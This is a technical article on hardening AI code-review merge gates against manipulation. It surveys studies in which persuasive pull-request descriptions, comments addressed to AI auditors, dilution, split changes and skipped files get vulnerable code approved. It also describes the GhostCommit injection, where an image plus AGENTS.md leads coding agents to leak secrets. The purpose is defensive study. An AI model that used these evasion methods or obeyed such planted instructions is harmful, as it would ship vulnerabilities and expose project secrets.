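According to GitHub, administrators can separately set a rule that automatically requests a Copilot review of every pull request, including drafts and each new push. Accounts on the rule's bypass list don't get the automatic review. The rule also doesn't require the review to be favourable. GitHub's guide describes "Approve" reviews as an option but not "Request changes" reviews, so a critical Copilot review appears to withhold one approval without blocking the merge. If a colleague approves the bookshop's change, it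 may be merged despite Copilot's objection.

By default, according to GitHub, Copilot reads its custom instructions and agent skills (stored workflows for particular tasks) from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. The bookshop's contributor could therefore edit AGENTS.md in the same pull request as the unsafe query, which is a serious weakness once a project lets Copilot's approval count. An administrator should be able to limit this risk by excluding every instruction file from the paths Copilot may approve, including CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md, REVIEW.md and Copilot's own instruction files.

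The author can also influence how thorough the review is. Copilot offers a quick "Lite" review and a deeper "Balanced" one, and recently added "Max". When a new pull request triggers a review, the author's default level takes priority over the repository's. GitHub describes no rule that gives less weight to an approval from a Lite review. A newer "Adaptive" setting, which GitHub announced in November, lets Copilot choose the level based on the complexity and risk of the change. This takes the choice away from the author, but a change that looks routine may get a lighter review. A gate can read the review level through GitHub's API, when that information is available, and refuse approvals from reviews that were too shallow.

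In other respects, Copilot gives authors less opportunity to influence its findings than Cloudflare's reviewer does. It can't see replies to its comments, so an author can't use them to argue it out of a finding. But since November, later reviews of the same pull request collapse and then hide findings unrelated to the most recent changes. If the first review flags the query and the contributor then pushes an unrelated edit, someone who reads only the latest review could miss the warning.

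### The fault in CodeRabbit's pipeline

Alexopoulos and colleagues accidentally discovered a serious failure of this kind of machinery, a bug that caused the three CodeRabbit approvals that remained after redaction. Before trying any persuasion, they submitted the 16 vulnerable changes with descriptions and commit messages that only named the changed files. CodeRabbit rejected 13 and approved three. Once the researchers emulated a fix for the bug, CodeRabbit rejected those three in every repeat review. They reported the bug to CodeRabbit, which acknowledged it, and are withholding the details pending coordinated disclosure.

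The sample is small, but none of these three changes contained persuasive text, so a defence against it would not have helped. The repeat reviews show that the product could recognise the flaws once the fault no longer interfered. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

A fault in a shared product can also affect many projects at once. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that CodeRabbit had more than 200,000 installations on GitHub as of March 2026. Its customers can't inspect the pipeline, but they can test it from outside. The bookshop could keep a private copy of its repository, regularly submit a few known vulnerabilities with plain descriptions, and check that the whole gate blocks them. This would detect a failure even if nobody knew its cause.

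### A valid verdict can still be wrong

Even if every step works, the gate will carry out whatever the reviewer decided, including a wrong decision. In one attack by Alexopoulos and colleagues, a change to Strapi, a popular website content manager, restored a flaw that let users read private data. The change's description included a bogus mathematical proof that the code was safe. Claude Code praised the description's analysis and scored the change ten out of ten for security. A strict format would have recorded that score correctly, and a signature would have preserved it.

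Research on language models as judges in other settings suggests that such errors are common. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed features that don't affect whether code is correct, such as variable names, comments and formatting, and the judges' correctness scores shifted across several models and programming languages. Alexopoulos and colleagues based their fixed templates on three of these manipulations, but the templates were largely ineffective. One backfired: Claude Code had approved a change with a plain description, but rejected it when the description claimed a protection that the diff removed.

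Models that give yes-or-no judgements can be easy to trick into a wrong "yes". In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked models whether an answer matched a reference solution. Some models accepted answers that were only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Training a judge with such answers as negative examples largely fixed the problem. A code reviewer has a harder task and more material to examine, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to test a gate with empty and nonsensical submissions as well as clever ones.

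Judges can also mistake correct code for defective code. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that Jin and Chen found in 2025 that models often did this when comparing code with a written specification, and that more elaborate prompts tended to make the problem worse. Asking the reviewer for a longer explanation before its verdict is therefore not a dependable remedy.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when it came as a user's follow-up than when the same argument was presented side by side with the original answer. This is relevant to systems like Cloudflare's, where the coordinator considers developers' replies. A safer design would send a disputed finding to a fresh review that considers both positions together, and keep the original block in place until that review is finished.

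Only one of the 33 vulnerabilities in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues was still detected through all ten rounds of revision. It was a call to `eval()`, a function that runs text as code, in the database administration tool pgAdmin. CodeRabbit flagged the call every time, regardless of the arguments in the description, which the researchers attribute partly to the product's simpler reasoning. A project can get the same consistency from a fixed rule that blocks any new `eval()` call until a person has cleared it.

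## What can pass because the reviewer never examines it?

An AI reviewer, like a rule that blocks new `eval()` calls, can only catch problems in the files it examines. The bookshop's reviewer can correctly find nothing wrong in five of six changed files while the unsafe query merges in the sixth. This is audit evasion, in which the attacker keeps the harmful code out of the reviewer's view and so doesn't need to deceive it. Coverage is easier to check than judgement, because ordinary software can count the files and characters a model received.

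### Scripts too large for the model

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat researchers found a customer's script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI auditors that the code was harmless. The script ran on Workers, a Cloudflare service that hosts customers' code. To find out whether such comments work, Cloudflare (2026) took 100 scripts that its production rules had identified as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and proxies. The researchers inserted up to 1,000 similar comments at random points in each script and asked seven unnamed models for a verdict, making 18,400 calls by their count. The size of the script mattered far more than the comments:

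| Script size | Scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but seven models judging 100 scripts in 23 versions each would make 16,100. Eight models would make exactly 18,400. The 70.8% for three scripts also fits eight answers per script (17 of 24), but not seven. Cloudflare probably ran an eighth model, or ran one model twice, without listing it. The effect of size is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

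Cloudflare's conclusion that sparse comments fool models and dense ones expose the attacker is less secure, because file size alone could explain the drop in detection. Detection averaged 67.3% for the original scripts, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, 77.0% when they made up 1–10%, and at least 97.9% when they made up more than a quarter. But a few comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models did badly on large files even without added comments, detecting an average of about 51% of the 64 scripts over 100 KB.

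On the full set, adding 20 comments barely changed the average for the seven models (68% to 67%), although one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. Adding 1,000 comments raised the average to 75%, so heavy repetition seems to make models more likely to flag the code.

The low detection rate for the largest scripts could have two causes. The harmful lines may fall outside the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so the model never receives them. Or they may fit in the window, but the model overlooks them among so much harmless code. Cloudflare describes both problems, but its figures can't separate them. The largest window in the study held 2.8 MB, so no model received the whole of any of the 33 scripts over 3 MB. The smallest held 376 KB, so truncation also affected some mid-sized scripts.

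Oddly, the model with the smallest window detected 90% of the original scripts. If that rate covers all 100, the model flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest scripts after seeing at most an eighth of each, and accounted for about half of all detections in that group. The text it received may have included the harmful part, or the model may flag almost everything. We can't tell which, because the study included no harmless scripts.

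The sample has other limits. Cloudflare's rules had already caught every script, so the study shows that models can miss attacks that fixed rules detect, but not how often they miss attacks that the rules don't detect. Most of the scripts were also written to do harm, whereas the bookshop's change is a useful feature with one bad line.

A gate can prevent truncation by measuring each file before the review and rejecting any pass based on partial text. Cloudflare suggests prioritising functional code over boilerplate and library code when a script is too large. This makes sense for sorting huge numbers of scripts, but in a merge gate an attacker could easily hide malicious code in what looks like a library. It is safer to split the file at function boundaries, with some overlap, and review every piece. Splitting can hide a flaw that spans two pieces, so static analysis should still run on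 the whole file. If the file is a copy of a published library, the gate can compare its checksum with the publisher's release instead.

### Harmful lines among many harmless ones

*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) provides better evidence of dilution. The researchers built 208 attacks on ten real projects, nearly all written in Python. Each attack consists of two to eight parts, usually two or three, that together create a vulnerability. The researchers confirmed each vulnerability with a proof-of-concept exploit, a runnable test that triggers it, and checked that removing any one part disabled the exploit without breaking the program.

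One experiment mixed each attack with 24 genuine, harmless pull requests. Three review tools, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed them either one at a time or all together. An attack counted as detected only if at least one finding identified both the planted vulnerability and the pull request that introduced it.

| Review tool | Attack alone, in one pull request | With 24 others, reviewed one at a time | With 24 others, reviewed together |
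| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCodeReview | 56% | 50% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 60% | 22% |
| Copilot | 61% | 54% | 22% |

Two dozen ordinary pull requests would probably fit in the model's context window, so dilution is a likelier explanation than truncation, though Wang and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

An attacker can get some of the same effect within a single pull request. The researchers tested this on six combinations of tool and model. Detection was 10 to 18 percentage points lower when they combined each part of an attack with a genuine change, under a description that plausibly covered both, than when they submitted the parts in separate pull requests. To address this, a gate can limit the size of pull requests and require unrelated changes to be submitted separately.

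### Changes split over several pull requests

Suppose the bookshop's contributor first adds a helper function, described as a tool for staff reports, that runs any query text it receives. A month later, a second pull request connects the search box to the function. The first change looks harmless because no customer can reach the function, and the second because it contains no visible query.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, splitting an attack like this left detection unchanged or raised it by up to 5 points on all six systems. Each part gave the reviewer another chance to catch the attack, and the reviewer could find the earlier parts in the repository. However, scattering the parts among 16 harmless pull requests, reviewed one at a time, reduced detection by 5 to 13 points. Blocking access to the project's history reduced it by a further 4 to 11 points on the three tools running Haiku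 4.5.

One safeguard is a cumulative review, which looks at the combined effect of recent changes. It would need to be selective, because giving the model everything merged in the past month would recreate the conditions in which detection fell to 16–22%. Even a perfect selection might add little, since reviewers who saw a complete attack on its own did no better than those who saw it in parts. It seems more promising to compare one sensitive area, such as the bookshop's database code, with the version from the last full review and send the model only the net difference. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

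A reviewer can also examine all the code and still miss many attacks. The best system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, detected 79% of the attacks when it received each one whole. In one case, two edits together let a stolen login cookie keep working after a password reset. The reviewer described both edits correctly but treated them as deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience.

### Files the reviewer skips

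Review tools skip some files to save money and avoid useless comments. CodeRabbit's *Path-based review instructions* lists the files it skips by default, including images, documents, compiled programs, archives, lock files, checksum files and minified code (code compressed for faster loading). CodeRabbit also skips folders with names such as `generated`, although the code's author chooses the folder's name and may have written its contents by hand. A later version of the documentation describes a rule that skips files with names resembling those of automatically bundled code. CodeRabbit acknowledges that a handwritten file could match this rule by chance, but an attacker could also match it on purpose.

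According to GitHub, Copilot skips log files, SVG images and files that manage dependencies, such as `package.json`. An SVG image can contain a script that runs in a visitor's browser, and `package.json` can contain commands that run during installation. Bito's *Excluding files, folders, or branches with filters* lists .json, .yml and .md among the file types its reviewer ignores by default. On GitHub, .yml files define automated jobs, and .md files include AGENTS.md.

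A gate can safely skip a file only if nothing will later read it, run it or build from it. The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated the risk of skipping other files with an attack called GhostCommit. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a pull request that adds an image containing written instructions and an AGENTS.md file that directs coding agents to it. When a developer later gives an agent an ordinary task, the agent reads the image, follows the instructions and writes the project's secrets into the code in a disguised form.

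NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that human review, AI review of the text and secret scanning all failed against this attack. The outcome depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but not in Claude Code, where every model tested refused. A project seldom controls which tools its contributors use, so it is safer to stop the image before it is merged. Software can extract any text from the image for the reviewer, or a person can open it, and any change to AGENTS.md should need a person's approval.

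Other skipped files need different checks:

- **Generated code:** the gate can run the generator again and compare the result.
- **Compiled programs and archives:** the gate should block them unless it can rebuild them from reviewed source.
- **Dependencies:** a fixed program can list every new package and version, confirm the checksums and send the new package code for a separate review.

Dependencies need a further precaution because their code may arrive after the review. If the bookshop's change accepts any version of a package from 2.0 upwards, the package's owner can publish a harmful version next week, and the next build may download it. A lock file prevents this, but Cloudflare's, CodeRabbit's and Copilot's reviewers skip lock files, so something else has to check them.

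Administrators can also create gaps by excluding files from review. GitHub explains that Copilot doesn't review files covered by a project's content exclusions, and since June, repository administrators have also been able to set excluded paths for its code reviews (GitHub, 2026). A project may exclude its most sensitive files to keep them away from the model, but a harmful change to those files could do the most damage, so excluded files need a human reviewer.

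### A coverage record for the bookshop's change

Suppose the contributor has moved the unsafe query into a folder called `generated`, and the pull request changes six files. The reviewer finds nothing wrong in the text it receives and returns a pass. The gate then compiles this record:

| Changed file | Text the model received | Other checks | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `shop/search.py` | All 9 KB | Static analysis: no alerts | Covered |
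| `shop/generated/order_query.py` | None (skipped folder) | No generator produces this file | Block |
| `static/search-icon.png` | None (image) | None | Block until a person opens it |
| `static/charts.min.js` | None (minified, 3.4 MB) | Checksum matches the publisher's release | Covered |
| `poetry.lock` | None (lock file) | No new packages; checksums valid | Covered |
| `AGENTS.md` | All 2 KB | Needs a person's approval | Waiting |

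A gate that looked only at the verdict would merge this change. With the record, it blocks, although nobody has yet noticed the flaw.

The list of changed files, including renamed and deleted ones, has to come from Git's comparison of the two versions, because the pull request description or the reviewer's summary could omit a file. The software that sends text to the model should record which files it sent, since a model's statement that it has read a file is weak evidence. Any changed file without a completed check should block the merge.

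Some products already supply part of this record. By default, CodeRabbit posts a comment listing the configuration it used, the commits it reviewed and the files it skipped. This helps a person who reads the comment, but the gate needs the same information in a form it can act on.

Even a complete list of changed files can miss the relevant code because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a vulnerability may be visible only in unchanged code elsewhere in the repository. The record should therefore also list the unchanged files the reviewer opened, although no simple rule can determine whether those were enough.

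The reviewer's instructions need the same check. According to GitHub, Copilot read only the first 4,000 characters of some instruction files until June 2026. If the bookshop's rule against pasted queries came later in such a file, Copilot would not have read it.

### From the reviewed code to the live servers

Tying each approval to a commit hash catches edits made between the review and the merge. But the live servers run a build, which may contain something that the reviewed commit doesn't. The XZ Utils backdoor relied on such a difference. Its main code was hidden in binary test files in the repository, but the script that activated it was in the release archives and not in the repository.

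The bookshop should build its releases from the merged commit, on a system that contributors can't alter, and deploy only files whose hashes match that build. Comparing the files with a second build from a separate system gives stronger assurance, because an attacker would have to tamper with both systems in the same way to go unnoticed. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same output. Regular comparisons between the live servers and the approved build can also catch edits made directly on a server.

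### What the audit log must hold

Suppose the unsafe query reaches the live site anyway, and a year later the bookshop discovers that someone has been reading other customers' orders. An investigator needs to know whether the reviewer saw the query and why the gate let it through. Running the review again won't settle this. The model's verdicts vary, its developer may have withdrawn it, and the author may have edited the description since. The log therefore has to preserve the original review:

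- the hashes of the reviewed commit and the main branch, with the title, description and comments as they stood at the time;
- the coverage record and the exclusion rules then in force;
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools;
- everything the model received, every tool call with its result, and the model's unedited answers;
- the results of the other checks, the rule that decided the outcome, and the name and reason of anyone who overrode it;
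- the hash of the build that went live.

Wang and colleagues kept much of this for their experiments, including each full report, the record of tool use and the commit under review. A gate's log should also include failed and repeated reviews. In Cloudflare's study, two of the strongest models sometimes returned garbled answers or refusals when a script contained 1,000 comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its figures on the share of comments, which is reasonable in an experiment. In a gate, however, a run of such failures could be the first sign of an attack. Earlier rejected versions of a pull request can also reveal an adaptive attacker.

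The log should also record changes to the gate's settings. For Copilot's content exclusions, GitHub shows who last changed the settings and when, and links to an audit log of the excluded paths. If the bookshop's database folder had been excluded, the investigator could find out who excluded it and whether they did so shortly before the harmful change.

Neither the job that runs the reviewer nor anyone who can merge code should be able to alter or delete log entries. Read access to the log also needs to be restricted, because it contains private code and possibly secrets that a tool printed during the review. The log contains whatever the attacker wrote too, so an investigator who asks a language model to summarise it exposes that model to the same text.

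## What evidence can a gate gather for itself?

A reviewer that receives every changed file in full still misses many flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight current models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%, although nobody was trying to deceive them. Among specialised security tools, OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws, mostly because it abstained, while Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 points more at a higher cost.

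A gate therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the code. Ordinary software can produce several kinds, and the bookshop's audit comment can't affect any of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What a clean result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | A line matches a known dangerous pattern | Flaws that no rule describes |
| Tests | The program gives a wrong result for a particular input | Every input the tests don't try |
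| Fuzzing (running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs) | Some input makes the program crash or break a stated rule | Flaws that cause no visible failure |
| Proof-of-concept exploit | An attacker can trigger the vulnerability | Other ways to trigger it |
| Machine-checked proof | The code meets its specification for every input | Anything the specification omits or gets wrong |

### When the attacker changes the code

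Most of the attacks described so far leave the harmful code alone and change the text around it. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (October 2026), Gong and colleagues tested an attacker who revises the code itself after each rejection, removing the problem the reviewer named but keeping the vulnerability.

The study used 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 projects in eight languages. Each came with a proof-of-concept exploit that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the developers' fixed version. For each vulnerability, an attacking model put the flaw back, opened a pull request with a neutral description, and had up to five rounds of review. The reviewers were Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Both could run the code as well as read it.

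An attack counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the change and a separate evaluator then exploited the exact version the reviewer had approved. A researcher who rated a sample without knowing these results agreed with them in 61 of 64 cases. The table gives successes out of 159. It includes three text-based attacks from earlier studies, which Gong and colleagues ran on the same vulnerabilities.

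| What the attacker changed | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
| The title and description, revised after each rejection | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| The title and description, in five fixed versions | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| A code comment, revised after each rejection | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |

The revised descriptions follow the method that won approval for 32 of 33 changes in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. They succeeded much less often here, probably because the models were newer, the reviewers could run code, and the limit was five rounds instead of ten.

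Text can still help an attacker who also changes the code. Against Sonnet 5, an attacker who could revise the code, edit the description and reply to the reviewer succeeded in 70 of 159 cases (44.0%), compared with 20.8% for code revisions alone. Adding only description edits (25.8%) or only replies (22.6%) made no statistically significant difference. In one case, the attacker repaired part of the flaw and claimed that the repair also protected the rest, and the reviewer accepted this without tracing the code. Withholding descriptions and replies from a gate's security reviewer would probably bring the success rate back towards 20.8%, but not below it.

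### How much should a rejection explain?

The attacker learns from the reviewer's feedback, so Gong and colleagues repeated the code attack on Sonnet 5 while giving the attacker less feedback. With only the verdict, the attacker succeeded in 19 cases (11.9%). Adding the location of the problem raised this to 25 (15.7%), and adding the explanation raised it to 33 (20.8%). Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but with both additions the attacker gained 14 cases and lost none.

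Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback at first, then withholding locations and explanations once a security-sensitive problem appears. This would hurt honest contributors, who need the same information and vastly outnumber attackers. The paper cites SWE-Review, a 2026 study in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had rightly rejected. The agents fixed 8% when given only the verdict and 21% when also given an explanation. Explanations made honest repairs about 2.6 times as frequent and successful attacks about 1.7 times as frequent, although the two tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

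Withholding explanations would also leave the attacker with 19 of the 33 successes. And if the reviewer withholds them only for security problems, the attacker can infer from a missing explanation that it has found one. It seems better to send the full explanation to a maintainer, who can decide how much to pass on to a stranger. For common flaws, the reply can state just the required fix. The bookshop's contributor needs to know that search terms must go to the database separately, but doesn't need an example of an input that breaks the current code.

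A limit on resubmissions would have to be strict to make much difference. Ten of the 33 successful attacks won approval in the first round, before the attacker had received any feedback, and 26 had won it by the third.

### What stricter reviews caught

Gong and colleagues then tried five defences on the 33 attacks that Sonnet 5 had approved, again with full feedback and up to five rounds. One defence replaced Sonnet 5 with Fable 5.1, a stronger Anthropic model. The others kept Sonnet 5 and changed its instructions or its evidence.

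| Review | Attacks caught, of 33 | Total review cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary review | 0 | $12 |
| Ordinary review by the stronger model | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis, with a block on unresolved confirmed findings | 20 | $50 |
| Full recheck of the whole change in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Root-cause check | 23 | $52 |
| Supplied exploit, to run before approving | 29 | $73 |

The root-cause check tests whether a revision prevents the underlying security violation. An ordinary reviewer tends to check whether the author has dealt with its last objection, and the attack exploits that habit. This is most dangerous when the reviewer has blocked the change for the wrong reason, which Chen and colleagues call a verdict–diagnosis gap. But a root-cause check can also test for the wrong cause. In one case, the reviewer confirmed that the code no longer allowed one kind of tampering, but the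 actual flaw, a runaway recursion that crashes the program, remained.

These counts probably overstate the defences' benefit a little. Ordinary review scores zero because the test set contains only attacks it approved, and a second ordinary review would presumably have caught some of them by chance. Gong and colleagues also didn't run the defences on the 126 attacks that ordinary review had blocked, some of which a reviewer with different instructions might have approved.

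The root-cause check cost about $1.58 per attack, compared with $0.36 for ordinary review. The same difference across Cloudflare's 48,095 monthly merge requests would add roughly $58,000 a month, though most honest changes need fewer rounds. Gong and colleagues suggest using ordinary review as a cheap first pass and switching to a stricter review when a security risk appears. A fixed rule, such as a list of sensitive folders, should trigger the switch, because if the first reviewer decided, an attack that fooled it would never reach the second.

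The test for false rejections ran all six configurations on the developers' real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, and all 198 reviews approved the fix. This is encouraging, but it covers only 33 different changes. For any one configuration, no rejections in 33 reviews is compatible with an underlying false-rejection rate as high as about 9%. The fixes were also finished repairs that projects had already accepted, and everyday feature work probably gives a strict reviewer more to object to.

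The paper recommends that AI developers train models to notice descriptions that don't match the code and to keep track of the original vulnerability through successive revisions. It advises people who submit agent-written changes to check the description and replies against the final diff and correct any unsupported security claims.

### Static analysis

The audit comment doesn't affect an analyser's rules, but how well those rules find flaws depends heavily on the code. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four analysers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half with a planted flaw. GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, flagged 97.0% of the vulnerable programs, but also 68.2% of the safe ones. Detection is much lower on real projects. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's standard queries found 20.0% of a set of known vulnerabilities. *Static Analysis Guidance for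 Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that analysers flagged only 4.2–5.6% of working AI-written programs that had failed a security test. They flagged far more in another set, where a language model had decided which programs were insecure, but those flags were no more informative.

An alert can also be weak evidence that code is dangerous. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested Semgrep, another popular analyser, on almost 20,000 C and C++ cases from a decade of development. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones.

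A gate that blocked on every alert from a general rule set would therefore stop a lot of sound work and still miss most flaws. Blocking on a few rules that fit the project's own code makes more sense, and a language model can help write them. In *QLCoder*, a model wrote a query for each known vulnerability, and CodeQL ran it. About half of the queries caught the flaw and raised no false alarm on the fixed version. A project could add such a rule after every security incident. The rule runs without the model, so nothing a later contributor writes in a description can influence it.

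Analysers should scan the code as it will stand after the merge. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) contains 15 Python vulnerabilities that developers introduced over several commits. Scanning each commit separately caught two of them, and scanning the accumulated code caught four. Four is still a poor result, but the wider scan takes little extra work.

Code authors can influence an analyser directly through suppression comments, which tell it to ignore a line. Semgrep obeys these comments by default. It also skips test folders and files over 1 MB, and its documentation warns that once a repository has a custom ignore file, developers can edit it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) reports that some AI security scanners built on other analysers obey suppression comments without telling the user.

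Banning suppression comments would be impractical because developers need a way to dismiss false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects. Across all the projects it studied, 50.8% of suppressions silenced no warning, and some of these could hide future warnings. A gate can instead run the analyser with suppression comments switched off and keep the approved exceptions in a list on the main branch. A new exception then needs a person's approval before it takes effect.

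### Letting a model sort the alerts

When analysers raise too many false alarms, a language model can sort the alerts. On the OWASP Benchmark, at least one of the four analysers flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. Xiong and Zhang found that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 reduced this to 6.3%. On 50 newer alerts from C and C++ projects, the same agent dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only one of 28 real problems.

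Other combinations were dangerous. On alerts from real Java projects, a GPT-5 agent recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate of any configuration on those alerts, but the published percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real problems. A DeepSeek Chat agent dismissed none of the real problems but recognised only 38.7% of the false alarms. The samples are small and the models all date from 2025, so the exact rates matter less than the general point that a filter's success with false alarms doesn't show how many real problems it dismisses.

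Using a model to sort alerts also means the author's text can influence the result again. The analyser ignored the audit comment, but an agent that opens the file to judge the alert will read it. A model can decide which alerts people look at first, but it shouldn't be able to clear a blocking alert by itself.

Models also rely too much on an analyser's report that code is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 11 model configurations C and C++ functions with notes from an analyser, some true and some fabricated. False notes that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy.

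The models' answers suggest this happens because a model usually looks for a check, and finds it, when a note says the check is missing, but tends to move on when a note says it is there. DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect the error if it looked.

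Instructions in the main prompt were an unreliable defence. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first test, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a gain that could be chance. It worked better to verify the claims in a separate call and show the reviewer which ones the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised DeepSeek Chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's 6-point gain was not statistically significant.

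Thornton's static-analysis hints worked well partly because they were alerts. A clean scan is a kind of assurance, and a reviewer that sees it may be less careful. The gate can send the analyser's result straight to the decision program instead. If the reviewer needs assurances to understand the code, a separate call should verify them first. Removing true assurances can also weaken the review, since it lowered detection by 10 points in one of Liu and Gao's tests.

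### Tests and fuzzing

The bookshop's existing tests probably search for a few orders and check the results. The unsafe query passes them all, because it works correctly for ordinary search terms.

Even good tests leave a lot unchecked. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 real problems in open-source projects, and 85.0% of its fixes passed tests that it hadn't seen. An auditing model then looked for inputs on which those fixes behaved differently from the developers' own. After the audit, 58.2% of the 500 fixes remained, so almost a third of those that had passed the tests failed the audit. Some of the differences may concern behaviour that the original bug report didn't specify. Nobody in this study was trying to hide anything, whereas an attacker would deliberately choose cases that the tests omit.

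An attacker can also use the pull request to change or delete tests, or to alter the settings that decide which tests run. The gate can't forbid this, because a legitimate change in behaviour often requires a change in the tests. But it can run the main branch's tests on the new code as well as the pull request's own, and have a person approve any change to an existing test or its deletion. Security tests are safer when they run outside the program they test, since code in the same process could tamper with the result. For the bookshop, the gate would send search requests to a copy of the site running in a sandbox.

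The gate can also write new tests that the change's author has never seen. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests before a change is merged that should fail if the change contains a bug. Among 22,126 generated tests, methods that took the change into account produced four times as many possible catches as methods for writing ordinary regression tests. Many failures were false alarms, so Meta added automatic checks that cut human review by 70%. Text controlled by the change's author might steer a test-writing model towards weak tests, which is a reason to run these tests in addition to the existing ones.

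Fuzzing tries far more inputs than anyone could write by hand. It is good at finding memory errors in languages such as C. These errors often crash the program, and the fuzzer saves an input that reproduces the crash. Fuzzing would be less use against the bookshop's flaw, because a manipulated query can return other people's orders without any error. The fuzzer would need a rule to check, for example that a search never returns another customer's order. Fuzzing also relies on a harness, a small program that feeds the generated inputs to the code. The harness usually sits in the repository, so the gate should protect it as it does the tests.

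### Exploits

A working exploit is the strongest evidence against a change, because nothing in the change's description can refute it. A failed exploit is much weaker evidence in the change's favour. Four attacks got past the supplied exploit, which Gong and colleagues attribute to paths or types of input that the exploit didn't cover, a reviewer that substituted a test for a different flaw, and missing software that prevented the exploit from running. In one of the four, the reviewer accepted protection that covered only HTTP addresses, even though it had noticed the same problem with other kinds of address.

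Some of these failures are avoidable. In *P2Patch* (2026), by Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, one agent repairs a vulnerability and another tries to exploit the result. Ordinary software, rather than either agent, determines whether they succeeded by running each exploit and recording whether it worked, was blocked or gave no clear result. The third category matters because an exploit that can't run looks the same as one the code blocked. A gate that follows this design, and blocks the change when a result is unclear, wouldn't let a model replace the exploit or ignore a missing tool.

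Gaps in an exploit's coverage are harder to avoid. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested their system on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another way to exploit the same flaw after a repair had blocked the first exploit. Human developers leave such gaps too. A 2016 fix to plexus-utils, a Java library, was meant to stop archives from writing files outside their target folder. It still let them write to a neighbouring folder whose name began with the same characters, and the project didn't close that gap for more than nine years.

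P2Patch adds each new exploit to the list that later repairs must block. With this method, the final repair blocked 84.7% of held-back exploits, compared with 78.1% for a single repair attempt by Claude Code. The held-back set contains only exploits that the official fix also blocks. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that a repair can still pass exploit replay, the developers' tests and fuzzing of similar inputs while the defect stays reachable by another route.

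Gong and colleagues tested an idealised case, in which they could supply an exploit because they knew which vulnerability each pull request contained. A real gate seldom has an exploit for a new change, because nobody yet knows of a flaw in it. But if the bookshop keeps an exploit for every vulnerability it has fixed and runs them all on each change, it can catch a contributor who reintroduces one of those flaws. For sensitive changes, an agent can also try to write a new exploit. The gate should block the merge if that exploit works, but shouldn't count a failed attempt as an approval.

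### Where proof is practical

A proof covers every possible input, not just the ones a test or exploit tries. A person or a model first writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do, and then writes a proof that the code does it. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

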